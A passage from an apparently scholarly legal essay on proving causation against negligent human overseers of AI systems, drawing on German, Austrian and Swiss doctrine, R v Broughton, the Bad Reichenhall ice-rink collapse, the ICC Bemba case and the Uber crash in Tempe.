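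Roxin's approach closes only half of the gap. The pharmacist raised the risk from 70% to 100% and is therefore responsible, but whether the developer raised it depends on when the court measures it. Before the event, nobody knew whether the pharmacist would read the order, so leaving out the warning clearly made an injury more likely. In hindsight, the missing warning added no risk because the pharmacist did not read the order. A court that measures risk with full hindsight would therefore blame the pharmacist and clear the developer, even though the developer's mistake may have affected thousands of orders.

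Puppe compares the case with one in which both the pharmacist and the developer are careful, so neither can use the other's failure as an excuse. Her test is then whether each failure is part of a sufficient explanation of the injury. The pharmacist's failure is, because an order approved unread always goes through. The developer's failure is harder to include in such an explanation, because a careful reader might catch the error even without a warning. The missing warning therefore explains the injury only with a probability of 70%, and a court would have to accept that as sufficient.

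The developer's failure does not excuse the pharmacist, whose lapse would have defeated even a good warning. Holding the pharmacist responsible may seem harsh when the software left a careful reader only a 30% chance of catching the error, and it is fair only if the developer also answers for the injury. Puppe's rule establishes that both are responsible, but does not settle how a court should divide the blame. It also does not help when an overseer was careful and the software made the error too hard to see. In that case only the developer is to blame, because the overseer committed no lapse.

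### Austria and Switzerland

Austria's Supreme Court has accepted the risk-increase approach in name since the 1970s. In March 1957, half a year before the German ruling on the lorry driver, OGH (1957) had already said that causation concerns only what actually happened, and that what would have happened if the accused had behaved differently is relevant to whether he committed the offence unlawfully. OGH (1975) then stated the principle that a court attributes a result to the accused if his unlawful conduct raised the risk compared with a lawful alternative.

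Later rulings have narrowed this considerably. A 1976 case treated an unlit lorry as raising the danger. In 1984 the court required a substantial increase, and in another case that year, about negligent insolvency, it looked back and compared what happened with imagined careful conduct. A 1988 ruling likewise requires proof that, viewed afterwards, the risk was higher than it would have been with careful conduct. None of these rulings puts a number on "substantial", so an overseer whose lapse raised the chance of injury from 70% to 90% could not tell from them whether that increase was substantial.

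In some cases the Austrian test comes close to the German one. According to the 1975 principle, lawful conduct would have prevented the harm in the case before the court, so the avoidability approach might have led to the same result. In 1986 the court described a risk as increased if lawful conduct would "with the greatest probability" have averted the harm, which is almost what a German prosecutor has to prove. Austria is therefore weaker evidence than its formula suggests for the claim that courts will punish people for harm that careful conduct might well not have prevented.

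A 1989 Austrian ruling marks a real difference because it treats whether lawful conduct would have prevented the result as a question of law, not of fact. If that is right, the rule that factual doubt favours the accused no longer applies directly, and a main objection to risk increase becomes much weaker. But the classification is odd. Whether a rested pharmacist who opened the record would have seen the date looks like a factual question about pharmacists, and calling it legal does not make the answer any more certain.

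Swiss courts stay closer to the avoidability approach. The Federal Supreme Court asks whether careful conduct by the accused would have prevented the harm, and it accepts a high degree of probability as sufficient, as in BGE 135 IV 56. Swiss writers call this the probability theory and contrast it with risk increase. As worded, the test requires somewhat less than the near-certainty of the German formula, but far more than an increased risk. An overseer whose diligence would have averted 62.5% of such injuries would have a good argument for acquittal in Switzerland as well as in Germany.

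The theory behind the Swiss test is less settled. Leu reports that Swiss case law has adopted the doctrine of objective attribution, the wider German framework that includes Roxin's test, but that the Federal Supreme Court sometimes has trouble stating its basic requirements. He cites five judgments from 2009 to 2019 that refer to objective attribution but give criteria that can establish only causation. Leu would go further than either side in the German dispute, because he thinks criminal law could do without parts of the doctrine, including the separate requirement of a link between breach and harm.

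## Help not called and warnings not given: R v Broughton and the Bad Reichenhall ice rink

The lorry driver in Germany's leading case drove too close to a cyclist, and nobody doubted that the lorry killed the cyclist. An overseer more often does harm by not acting, either missing an error or seeing it and telling nobody. Someone with a duty to act can be guilty of causing a death by failing to act, but this is harder to prove. When a person fails to call for help, their only link to the death is what the help would have achieved.

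### Four hundred metres from the medical tent

On 10 September 2017 Ceon Broughton and his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, were at Bestival, a music festival in Dorset. He gave her 2C-P, a psychedelic drug, and at about 4.30 pm they went into nearby woodland, where she reacted badly. *Causing Death by Failing to Seek Medical Help* (Storey, 2021) traces the evening through Broughton's calls, messages and videos. At about 6.45 pm her mother told him to take her to the medical tent, some 400 metres away. He did not, but he asked a friend at the festival to fetch medics, at about 7.15 pm and again at 8.50 pm. He could not explain where he was, and the friend sent them to the wrong wood. Broughton kept photographing her as she got worse, and by 11.25 pm she had probably died.

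A jury convicted Ceon Broughton in 2019 of gross negligence manslaughter, the English crime of causing a death by an exceptionally bad breach of a duty of care. He received seven years in prison for the manslaughter, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Rapper Ceon Broughton wins appeal against manslaughter conviction* (2020).

Only one expert, Professor Deakin, gave evidence about causation. He put Louella Fletcher-Michie's chance of survival at 90% if medical help had reached her by 9.10 pm. But he would not say beyond reasonable doubt that help would have saved her. Nobody had documented a death from 2C-P before, she had taken three stimulant drugs together, and the mechanism of her death was unknown.

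In August 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the trial judge should have withdrawn the case from the jury, because even the most favourable reading of the evidence could not prove causation.

### Why 90% was too little

The prosecution had proposed a test that was easier to meet, which was whether Broughton's negligence had deprived her of "a significant or substantial chance of survival". The court rejected this and required proof that medical help would have saved her life (2 Hare Court, 2020). A 90% chance of survival was not enough, because it left a "realistic possibility that she would not have lived". *R -v- Broughton*, by St Philips Chambers, quotes the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10% risk of death. Patients and doctors could call the chances of survival very good, but they could not be sure the patient would live.

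This is the avoidability approach. According to Pump Court Chambers' *Why was Ceon Broughton's conviction quashed*, the prosecution had to rule out the realistic or plausible ways she might have died, but not every conceivable one, and "would have lived" meant only that help would have prolonged her life significantly.

The 90% figure may even overstate the prosecution's case. It is the chance of survival with help, which corresponds to the diligent catch rate, D. It equals the attributable fraction only if nobody in her condition survives without help. If three in ten would have recovered without help, the fraction is (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 86%.

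The court refused to say what percentage would have been enough, because people do not think in percentages when they ask themselves whether they are sure. 2 Hare Court find this somewhat ironic, since lawyers may now cite the case to show that 90% is not enough.

The prosecution also had to identify a moment when the danger to her life was serious and obvious, Broughton was grossly negligent in not getting help, and help would still have saved her. Her chances of survival were better earlier in the evening, but the danger was less obvious then, and the court did not think he could be grossly negligent while he was actively trying to get medics. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* adds that Deakin never established when her condition became life-threatening.

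An overseer's case could face the same difficulty, because reporting a malfunction does the most good early, when the danger may not yet be obvious enough to make silence a crime. The court also said that an obvious risk must be glaring, not something that might emerge on further investigation. A pharmacist who would have had to open the patient's record to find the old kidney test would probably avoid a manslaughter conviction on that ground alone.

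### What would have been enough

The evidence of causation was stronger in *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026), a Court of Appeal case. Danielle Carr-Gomm, who had type 1 diabetes, stopped taking insulin at a workshop on slapping and stretching as a form of healing. She became seriously ill and died two days later, and a jury convicted the workshop's leader of manslaughter for failing to get her to take insulin or to summon help. Expert evidence was that she would have recovered if she had taken insulin on the first of those days. Doctors understand what a lack of insulin does and know how to treat it, whereas Deakin was dealing with an unfamiliar mixture of drugs. Causation was not a ground of appeal, however, so the court did not rule on the test. For an AI overseer, the nearest equivalent is a stop button that always works. If an operator ignored a clear alarm with minutes to spare, an expert could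 confidently say that pressing the button would have prevented the harm.

Less definite evidence has also gone to a jury. In *Misra* (2004), two doctors failed to treat a patient's infection after a routine operation. Under cross-examination, an expert said the patient would probably have survived with proper care, but he was not sure. When the prosecution questioned him again, he said he was as certain as one could be. The Court of Appeal held that causation was entirely for the jury to decide. It distinguished that ruling in *Broughton*, which it treated as a rare case where the jury had only the expert's evidence on causation.

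In *Causation in homicide*, Rasiah (2024) questions whether experts should speak in terms of legal proof. He quotes professional guidance that they should state how certain they are and leave the court to decide whether that meets the standard. This is a fair criticism of how Deakin gave his evidence, but his estimate would still have left a one-in-ten chance of death however he described it.

Storey thinks the test itself is wrong. The court relied on an 1882 case, *Morby*, in which the question was whether neglect had shortened a life. Storey considers this different from asking whether help would have prolonged it. The distinction is hard to see, because neglect shortens a life only if the person would have lived longer with proper care. His practical objection is stronger. Defence lawyers can nearly always suggest reasons why treatment might have failed, and here they could point to dark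 woods, a little-known drug and a hospital several miles away.

English courts do not always require avoidability, even in criminal cases. In *Wilson* (2019), which Rasiah discusses, an uninsured driver doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone killed a pedestrian who had run into the road. The chance that such a collision would be fatal was 31% at 40 mph and 7% at 30 mph. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for causing death while uninsured because his driving had significantly or materially increased the risk of death. On those figures, the attributable fraction is 24/31, or about 77%. The court accepted causation at that level, although it rejected it at 90% in *Broughton*. Its reasoning in *Wilson* rested on the purpose of one road traffic offence, so a prosecutor could not simply apply it to manslaughter.

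The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, proposed a broader rule in its 1989 draft criminal code. A person with a duty to act would cause a result by omitting an act that "might prevent its occurrence". That wording would have covered Broughton, and also a pharmacist with only a 30% chance of catching the error, but Parliament never enacted the code.

### The same rule in Germany

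German courts also require a probability bordering on certainty when the accused failed to act. In BGH (2010), the ruling on the Bad Reichenhall ice rink, the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that merely raising the risk is not enough. It added that "bordering on certainty" is the traditional description of how convinced a criminal court must always be, not a stricter standard for omissions. The court also said that grading probabilities as higher or lower does not capture how judges become convinced. The English court similarly refused to name a percentage. A German court that accepted Deakin's evidence would probably have acquitted Broughton too.

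Five days earlier, another panel of the court had ruled on a case that closely resembles an overseer dismissing alerts. In BGH (2010), a police officer had repeatedly switched off a fire alarm while a detainee died in a fire at the police station. One issue was whether an immediate response would have prevented the death, and the Federal Court found legal errors in how the trial court had assessed the evidence. Unlike the engineer at Bad Reichenhall, who could only warn other people, the officer could at least have gone to the cell himself.

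### A good report on a bad roof

The town of Bad Reichenhall in Bavaria ran an ice rink and a swimming pool in a complex that opened in 1973. In January 2003 it hired a structural engineer for a flat €3,000 to estimate the cost of repairs. It did not ask him to assess the roof's stability, which would have cost at least €30,000, but his job included looking at the whole roof structure from close up. He examined the first beam properly and looked at the others through a telephoto lens. In March he reported that the rink's supporting structure was in generally good condition. A closer look would have revealed open joints and brittle glue. The builders had mostly used a glue that moisture dissolves, and the roof had been too weak from the beginning.

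On 2 January 2006 the roof collapsed under heavy snow, killing 15 people and severely injuring six.

In November 2008 the regional court in Traunstein acquitted the engineer who had inspected the hall. It gave another engineer, who had helped build it, a suspended sentence of 18 months, as The Local reported in *Court orders retrial of Bad Reichenhall ice rink disaster* (2010). The court found that the inspecting engineer had breached his duty, but thought it highly likely that the town would have ignored a proper report. In 2002 an architect had advised the town to have specialists examine the building, and weeks later it told him it had changed its mind. In 2004 another architect called for a closer examination of the swimming pool's roof and got no response. The inspecting engineer had warned in 2001 that the glued joints of the entrance canopy were coming apart, but the town did nothing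 until a piece of the canopy fell off in 2005.

The Federal Court of Justice set the acquittal aside on 12 January 2010. It agreed that the engineer had a duty to protect the public, even though his contract was with the town. It also accepted the regional court's test of causation but faulted its treatment of the evidence. The two architects had only recommended further investigation, while a proper inspection would have given the town concrete signs of danger in the rink's own roof. The town's indifference to the architects' vague advice was therefore poor evidence of how it would have reacted to news of brittle glue.

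The regional court had also failed to consider cheaper precautions. A town reluctant to pay for a full investigation might still have lowered the amount of snow it allowed on the roof. On the morning of the collapse, the rink's manager measured 166 kg per square metre and was not worried, because a note in his files gave the limit as 175. After a warning of more snow, the staff decided to close the rink at 4 pm and clear the roof the next day. The roof fell at 3.55 pm. With a lower limit, the staff might well have emptied the building hours earlier.

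The court's main criticism was that the favourable report might itself have caused harm. The town may have welcomed it as an excuse to put off expensive work. If so, the engineer failed to warn the town and also gave it a reassurance that helped it do nothing. The court thought causation might be almost obvious if the evidence supported this account. This matters because people who would ignore a warning may still rely on an all-clear.

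Fall des Monats (2017), a series of case notes for German law students, welcomes the ruling on causation for its consistency. It interprets the judgment as urging trial courts to examine all the evidence and not to demand too much proof. On retrial, however, the regional court acquitted the engineer again in 2011. The Federal Court issued a further decision in February 2013, according to the database entry BGH's *Fahrlässige Tötung und Körperverletzung* (2010).

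### Presuming that the person warned would have acted

Puppe observes that German courts assume a person called to help would have helped, unless something suggests otherwise. The dispute begins when evidence, such as a file of ignored letters, indicates that this person might have failed to help.

The Federal Court treated the town's likely reaction as a question of fact. The prosecution had to prove that the town would have taken effective measures, and any reasonable doubt favoured the engineer. Under Puppe's solution to the ward doctor's case, the court would instead presume that the town would have done its duty.

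She cited the Federal Court's 2002 ruling on members of the East German Politburo as evidence that the court had adopted this solution. The Bad Reichenhall judgment makes her reading look too optimistic, because there the court confined that ruling's reasoning to groups that decide together. When company directors unanimously decide not to act, none of them can argue that the others would have outvoted him. The same applies when members of a body with a shared duty all stay silent. But the court held that successive failures by different people, like those of the engineer and the town, are not comparable.

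Other scholars, including Stratenwerth and Rudolphi, would apply the risk-increase approach here, because silence deprives the victim of a chance of rescue. Roxin has suggested that it might be enough that the omitted act would certainly have changed the dangerous situation, even if it might not have prevented the harm. The court left this possibility open.

Without Puppe's presumption, the worse a manager's record, the safer it is for subordinates to say nothing, and the manager can claim that nobody told him. But the presumption may lead a criminal court to convict someone of causing a death that a warning would not have prevented. It is easiest to defend when the recipient also had a duty to protect the victim and never had a chance to perform it. Even then, it should cover only whether the recipient would have acted, and the prosecution should still have to prove that the action would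 have worked.

### A manager who ignores alerts

Suppose a hospital assigns an overseer to monitor its drug-order system as a whole. The overseer sees that the doses are creeping upwards but reports it to nobody, and an excessive dose injures a patient. Only the manager can order a shutdown, and the manager has acted on four of the last ten reports. Even after an immediate order, the shutdown takes effect before the next dose only 90% of the time. If it does, there is a 95% chance that the patient escapes injury. Assuming that nobody else would have stepped in, the chance that a report would have prevented the injury is

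0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342, or about 34%.

Under the avoidability approach, a civil claim and a prosecution would both fail on these figures. Puppe's presumption raises the manager's figure from 0.4 to 1, and the chance that a warning would have prevented the injury to about 86%. That is enough for a civil claim but below the 90% that was too low for a conviction in *Broughton*. Under the risk-increase approach, a court could attribute the injury to the overseer without any presumption, because staying silent raised the chance of injury from about 66% to 100%.

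The figure of four in ten needs the same scrutiny as the town's ignored letters. If the six ignored reports were vague complaints and the four successful ones described specific dosing errors, the manager's record suggests that a specific report would have worked. But if the software had already sent the manager the same alert about the rising doses and the manager had ignored it, the manager would actually have failed, and Puppe accepts that the presumption no longer applies in that case.

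Each additional person who must act adds another factor to the multiplication. The table shows the chance that a report succeeds, assuming everyone after the overseer is equally reliable and nothing else can go wrong.

| People who must act after the report | Each acts 90% of the time | Each acts 95% of the time | Each acts 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
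| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |

Each person's rate must be the share of cases in which they act once everyone before them has acted, so the calculation does not assume that these people act independently. A director who nearly always approves a shutdown that the manager has requested has a high rate, even if they ignore most emails from junior staff.

If a report depends on seven people who each act 90% of the time, it is more likely to fail than succeed, even though none of them is especially careless. The avoidability approach therefore makes it hardest to blame the overseer at the start of a long reporting line, who may have been the only person to see the problem. It is easier to blame someone near the end who ignored the warning, because fewer other people still had to act.

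If an overseer ticks a box marked "reviewed, no concerns" and the manager keeps the system running because of it, the manager's habit of ignoring alerts is a much weaker excuse for the overseer than if the overseer had said nothing. The prosecution could argue, as the Federal Court suggested in the Bad Reichenhall case, that the reassurance itself helped to cause the harm.

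## A commander who failed to supervise: the Bemba case

The engineer at Bad Reichenhall could only warn the town about its roof. A military commander can give orders, but soldiers may disobey them, so it can be just as hard to prove what better supervision would have achieved. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes and crimes against humanity, faced this difficulty in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and at one stage its judges adopted the risk-increase approach as the test for a supervisor.

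Bemba led the Mouvement de Libération du Congo (MLC) and was commander-in-chief of its military branch. He sent troops to the Central African Republic, where they murdered, raped and robbed civilians over a wide area between October 2002 and March 2003, according to the trial findings summarised by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Bemba was in another country, and the prosecution accused him of failing to prevent or punish the crimes, not of committing them in person.

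### What Article 28 requires

The charge rested on Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the court. The article makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control "as a result of his or her failure to exercise control properly". He is responsible only if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them to the authorities. A commander who took all those measures is not guilty under Article 28, even if his soldiers still committed crimes.

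The words "as a result of" can be read in two ways. They may mean that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure, in which case the prosecution must prove causation, or only that his failure is the reason he is responsible. *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki* (Ozaki, 2016) compares the treaty's six official languages and finds that the English, Russian, Arabic and Spanish versions allow both readings, while the French and Chinese versions lean towards the second. The French version makes a commander responsible for his forces' crimes when he has not exercised proper control over them, and does not mention whether that failure caused the crimes.

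Ozaki chose the first reading, partly because the treaty requires judges to resolve ambiguity in a criminal definition in favour of the accused. That reading requires some link but leaves open how strong it must be.

### An increased risk is enough: the 2009 decision

Before an ICC trial, a separate panel of judges decides whether the evidence justifies one. In Bemba's case, this panel issued the *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). Steiner (2016) quotes its reasoning on causation in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*. The panel held that Article 28 requires a causal element and considered the but-for test. But it thought nobody could establish empirically what an omission had caused, or predict exactly what would have happened if the commander had done his duty. It concluded that the prosecution need only prove that his omission "increased the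 risk of the commission of the crimes charged".

The impossibility of certainty does not justify requiring only that the risk of the crimes increased, because a court can still ask whether proper control would probably have prevented them. The panel skipped that intermediate standard and did not say how large the increase in risk had to be.

### Why a soldier's choice matters

Risk increase is attractive in this setting because it is hard to establish what soldiers would have done under a more diligent commander. In the case of the lorry and the cyclist, the court could at least ask an expert how a drunken man might react, whereas a soldier decides for himself whether to loot a house, and a word from his officer might stop one soldier but not another. Ozaki notes that judges often have to assess hypothetical events, but that this is particularly hard when the events involve human actions,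 and harder still when the commander is far away and many other people stand between him and the crime.

Bemba reprimanded his troops after hearing that they were stealing from civilians and brutalising them. *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji* recounts that two witnesses said the crimes then diminished, two said nothing improved and one said things got worse. Since the witnesses disagreed about the effect of this warning, a court could hardly be sure what further orders would have achieved.

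A soldier's free choice does not in itself excuse the commander. Eboe-Osuji borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a man looking after a friend's house leaves it unlocked and a thief takes the spoons. The thief chose to steal, but the point of locking a door is to stop people who make that choice. In the same way, a commander's job is to control what his soldiers choose to do. The example does not remove the doubt about causation, because the thief might have broken a window if the door had been locked.

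Eboe-Osuji also quotes the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who addressed the same doubt when discussing who must pay for damage. Grotius excused a person who neglected a duty if the wrongdoer would certainly have caused the damage anyway. But a person who had helped the wrongdoer could not plead that someone else would have helped instead. German courts draw a similar line today, but they do not require certainty that the damage would have happened anyway.

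Unlike a single road accident, a commander's case can involve many crimes. Suppose his troops commit ten, and each had a one-in-three chance of being prevented by proper control. If these chances are independent, there is about a 2% chance, (2/3)¹⁰, that proper control would have prevented none of them. A court could then be 98% sure that his failure caused at least one crime, but only 33% sure of any particular one. A court that takes the crimes one by one must acquit him of all ten under the avoidability approach, but can convict him of all ten under the risk-increase approach, although on average between six and seven would have happened even with proper control.

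The 98% figure depends heavily on the ten cases being independent. If the ten soldiers belonged to one unit and would all have obeyed an order or all ignored it, the chance that the commander caused any of the crimes falls back to one in three. Similarly, if an overseer misses ten AI errors of the same kind on the same screen, those errors are closer to one test of attention than to ten.

### A conviction without an agreed test

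On 21 March 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba of two counts of crimes against humanity and three of war crimes, and they later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański*, from the later appeal, describes how the trial judges dealt with causation. The trial judges required "some form of personal nexus" between a person and the crime. They said this link clearly existed if proper control would have prevented the crimes, or if the crimes would not have been committed "in the circumstances in which they were". They added that the law required less, but did not say how much less, because they found the higher standard met.

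They said Bemba should have trained his troops better, issued a clear code of conduct and consistent orders, punished offenders, and paid and fed the soldiers adequately. He should also have shared information with the Central African authorities, planned operations so that soldiers had fewer opportunities to commit crimes, and withdrawn the troops earlier.

Some of these measures were much more certain to work than others. Withdrawing the soldiers would have stopped them from robbing people in Bangui, but training them better might not have. The finding on causation is therefore much easier to defend if Bemba had a duty to withdraw his troops, though Eboe-Osuji thinks withdrawal may be a last resort after everything else has failed. This again raises the problem of the lawful alternative. Switching off an AI system would also have prevented its later errors, but that is not evidence against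 an overseer whose job was to keep it running and check its output.

The second half of the trial judges' formula is also very easy to satisfy. Sending a patrol down a different road would have changed the circumstances of a crime without making it less likely. By the same reasoning, Puppe's signalman, who switched a doomed train from one blocked track to another, would count as having caused the passengers' deaths.

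Two of the three trial judges wrote separately to explain what they thought the lower standard was, and they disagreed. Steiner accepted the 2009 panel's wording about increased risk, but thought there must be at least a "high probability" that the crime would have been prevented, or not committed in the way it was, if the commander had done his duty. She compared the standards for omissions in several countries, including Brazil's "high degree of probability" and Germany's probability bordering on certainty.

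Despite its label, Steiner's test is closer to avoidability than to risk increase. Under the 2009 panel's wording, a commander whose failure raised the expected number of crimes from 40 to 60 could be held responsible for all 60. Under Steiner's test, those figures alone would not make him responsible for any of them, because the chance that proper control would have prevented any given crime was only a third (assuming that it would not have provoked other crimes). A court must still ask whether proper control would have prevented the crime, but Steiner requires a lower probability that it would have.

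Ozaki proposed that, at a minimum, a commander should be held responsible only for crimes that a reasonable person with his knowledge and powers could reasonably have foreseen as a result of his failure. Steiner objected that foreseeability belongs to the mental element of a crime. Foreseeability also limits the harms for which a careless person can be held responsible without showing that care would have made a difference. A commander may foresee that his troops will loot and still be unable to stop them.

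### The acquittal and its actual ground

The ICC's *Judgment* (2018) reversed Bemba's conviction on 8 June 2018 by three votes to two. The ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains that the majority dealt only with one ground of appeal and part of another, which it thought were enough to settle the case, so it did not decide what causation Article 28 requires. The majority held that the conviction covered criminal acts outside the charges, and that the trial judges had been unreasonable in finding that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures, because they had not properly considered the limits on what he could do.

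In the terms used for overseers, the second point is about the lapse, not its consequences. Eboe-Osuji, who voted with the majority, stressed that Bemba had reprimanded the troops, set up a commission of inquiry, convened a court-martial that convicted seven soldiers and asked the United Nations for help with investigations. He added that a commander has to do only what was necessary and reasonable at the time, not everything that seems necessary in hindsight. Monageng and Hofmański would have upheld the conviction and thought the majority gave too little weight to the trial judges' view of the evidence.

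The acquittal is therefore not authority against the risk-increase approach. The earlier conviction supports that approach only weakly, because the trial judges believed they had proof of something stronger. The legal scholar Sadat criticised the appeal ruling for leaving so much unsettled. Two appeal judges thought Article 28 required causation, and two thought it did not. Eboe-Osuji left room for both views. He accepted that the crimes must result from the commander's failure, but suggested that the commander's neglect of duty, and the danger the commander had created, might be enough to establish this.

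### The argument from personal guilt

Monageng and Hofmański based their argument for requiring causation on the principle that criminal law punishes people only for what they have personally done or taken part in. Article 28 makes a commander responsible "for crimes" committed by others. They argued that convicting him of a murder he had no connection with would violate that principle.

One reply is that the commander is being punished for his own neglect. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which did not require causation, once said that it charged a commander with his failure of control and not with his subordinates' crimes. But Ozaki points out that the tribunal's charges and convictions invariably referred to those crimes. Convicting a commander of murder while explaining that the punishment is for poor supervision does not answer the objection, though a separate offence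 of failing to supervise would.

The argument is strongest against dropping causation altogether. Its strength against a risk-increase test depends on how many crimes the commander added. A commander who raised the number of crimes from 40 to 60 has some connection with what happened, but he contributed nothing to two thirds of the crimes for which he would be convicted. Steiner's requirement of a high probability is easier to reconcile with personal guilt, but it would acquit more commanders who did make a difference.

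In *Separate opinion*, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, the two appeal judges who rejected a causation requirement, relied partly on timing. Article 28 also covers a commander who fails to report crimes, and a later omission cannot cause an earlier crime. If causation were required, they say, a commander could never be held responsible for a single crime, or for the first in a series, only for failing to report it.

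The 2009 panel had tried to avoid this by looking at later crimes, which soldiers are more likely to commit if earlier ones go unpunished. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison reply that this link needs proof too. The prosecution would have to show that the later offenders knew of the first crime, knew that the commander had known of it and deliberately done nothing, and gave this significant weight in deciding to commit their own. Steiner and Ozaki instead applied the causal requirement to the commander's continuing duty to train and supervise his troops, which exists before any crime. Monageng and Hofmański were not persuaded by this type of solution. If the prosecution can prove such an earlier failure, it can almost certainly convict the commander of failing to prevent the crime, so the separate duty to punish adds nothing.

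Van den Wyngaert and Morrison also objected to the idea of risk increase, arguing that a commander who does nothing leaves the risk where it was and so fails to reduce it rather than increasing it. This is correct compared with the moment before the omission. But Roxin compared the accused's conduct with what the law permitted, and a commander who does nothing leaves the risk higher than it would have been under proper control. Likewise, a pharmacist who approves orders without reading them does not make the AI system err more often, but lets more of its errors reach patients. The objection shows that "increase" is a misleading word for an omission, but it does not undermine Roxin's comparison.

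Eboe-Osuji argued instead that a commander helps to create the danger he then fails to control, because he trains, arms and deploys his troops. This is a good reason to expect more of a commander than of a bystander. It applies less well to an overseer such as the pharmacist, because the hospital put the drug-order system into use. In that respect the hospital, rather than the pharmacist, resembles a commander sending troops abroad.

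### Commanders who deploy autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. *Are Programmers in or out of Control* (2024), a chapter on criminal responsibility for these weapons and for self-driving cars, reports that militaries have not yet used such weapons widely, though one drone, the Kargu-2, may have operated autonomously in Libya in 2020. It adds that legal debate has focused more on the people who use or deploy the weapons than on those who program them. Much of that debate concerns "meaningful human control", which many consider necessary to avoid "responsibility gaps", where a weapon does unlawful harm and nobody can be held responsible.

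Article 28 is hard to apply to AI systems because it makes a commander answer for crimes committed by his forces, and an AI system cannot commit a crime. It can supply neither the guilty mind nor the conduct that criminal law requires. If a drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter, there may be no subordinate's crime for which the commander could answer. Prosecutors could charge him with a war crime of his own, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which a merely careless commander lacks. Extending command responsibility to weapons is tempting because under Article 28 it can be enough that the commander should have known.

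The chapter proposes holding programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee, and that fell within their functions. The same reasoning can extend to a commander, who may learn about a weapon's risks from its testing, legal review and previous record. For instance, smoke and camouflage can prevent a weapon from collecting accurate data. A commander who knows this and sends a drone into a smoke-filled street has taken a foreseeable risk. But as with Ozaki's test, showing that the risk was foreseeable does not show that a precaution would have saved the people who died.

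### Where software differs from a soldier

Investigators can rerun software on the same data if someone recorded it, whereas they cannot put a soldier back in the same situation to see what he would do under better orders. Such reruns can be useful evidence. Suppose a commander neglected to switch on a setting that makes a drone hold fire in smoke. If the drone holds fire in every rerun with the setting on, the commander's failure made the difference, and the prosecution does not need the risk-increase approach.

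Reruns may give a less definite answer when the software has a random element. The drone might fire in 60 of 100 reruns without the setting and 40 of 100 with it. These are the same figures as for the badly supervised troops, except that the court would have measured them instead of guessing. Reruns can also mislead. A system that learns during use may have changed since the attack, so investigators need the version that was running at the time. And once the drone behaves differently in a rerun, the recording cannot show where the people in the street would have gone next.

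The judges in Bemba's case could list what a good commander would have done, but had to guess how the soldiers would have responded. For most overseers of AI, including the pharmacist, the doubt is about what the overseer would have noticed. The software carries out every rejection, but nobody knows whether a careful reader would have noticed the old kidney test, and rerunning the software cannot answer that. The soldiers' free choice therefore doesn't directly support applying risk increase to the pharmacist. That has to be justified by the uncertainty of human attention. The comparison with soldiers is closer when an overseer can only give instructions to an AI system that may not follow them.

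A code of conduct or a court-martial also can't deter software, so the overseer of a drug-order system has to stop it, restrict it or get someone to repair it. This can make causation easier to prove. Unpunished soldiers may or may not offend again, but a software fault can recur until somebody fixes it. If the pharmacist notices one dose based on an old kidney test and tells nobody, a prosecutor blaming that silence for the next injury need only prove that a report would have led to a repair in time, not that there was a culture of impunity. If the system learns from its users' approvals, approving a wrong dose may also make the error more frequent, much as an unpunished crime may encourage the next one.

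## Supervising a self-driving car: the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

When a pharmacist approves an order without reading it, there is little evidence of what a careful reading would have achieved. A modern car can record its speed, what its sensors detected and sometimes where the person behind the wheel was looking. These records help show whether attention would have saved someone, and they played a large part in two American cases. In Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the person supervising an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. In Key Largo, Florida, a civil jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between an inattentive driver and Tesla, the maker of his car.

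### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 mph under the control of its automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

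The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, with several switches in between. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. It did not register that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

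Two of Uber's design choices then kept the car from braking hard. First, the system delayed emergency braking for one second, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Second, after the delay it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then, braking within the system's limits could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

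Vasquez looked down towards the centre console six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same street.

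### What an attentive operator could have done

Vasquez had almost no chance of preventing the crash because she was looking down for those five seconds. The lapsing catch rate, L, was therefore close to zero for this hazard, so the probability that her lapse caused the death is roughly the probability that an attentive operator would have prevented it.

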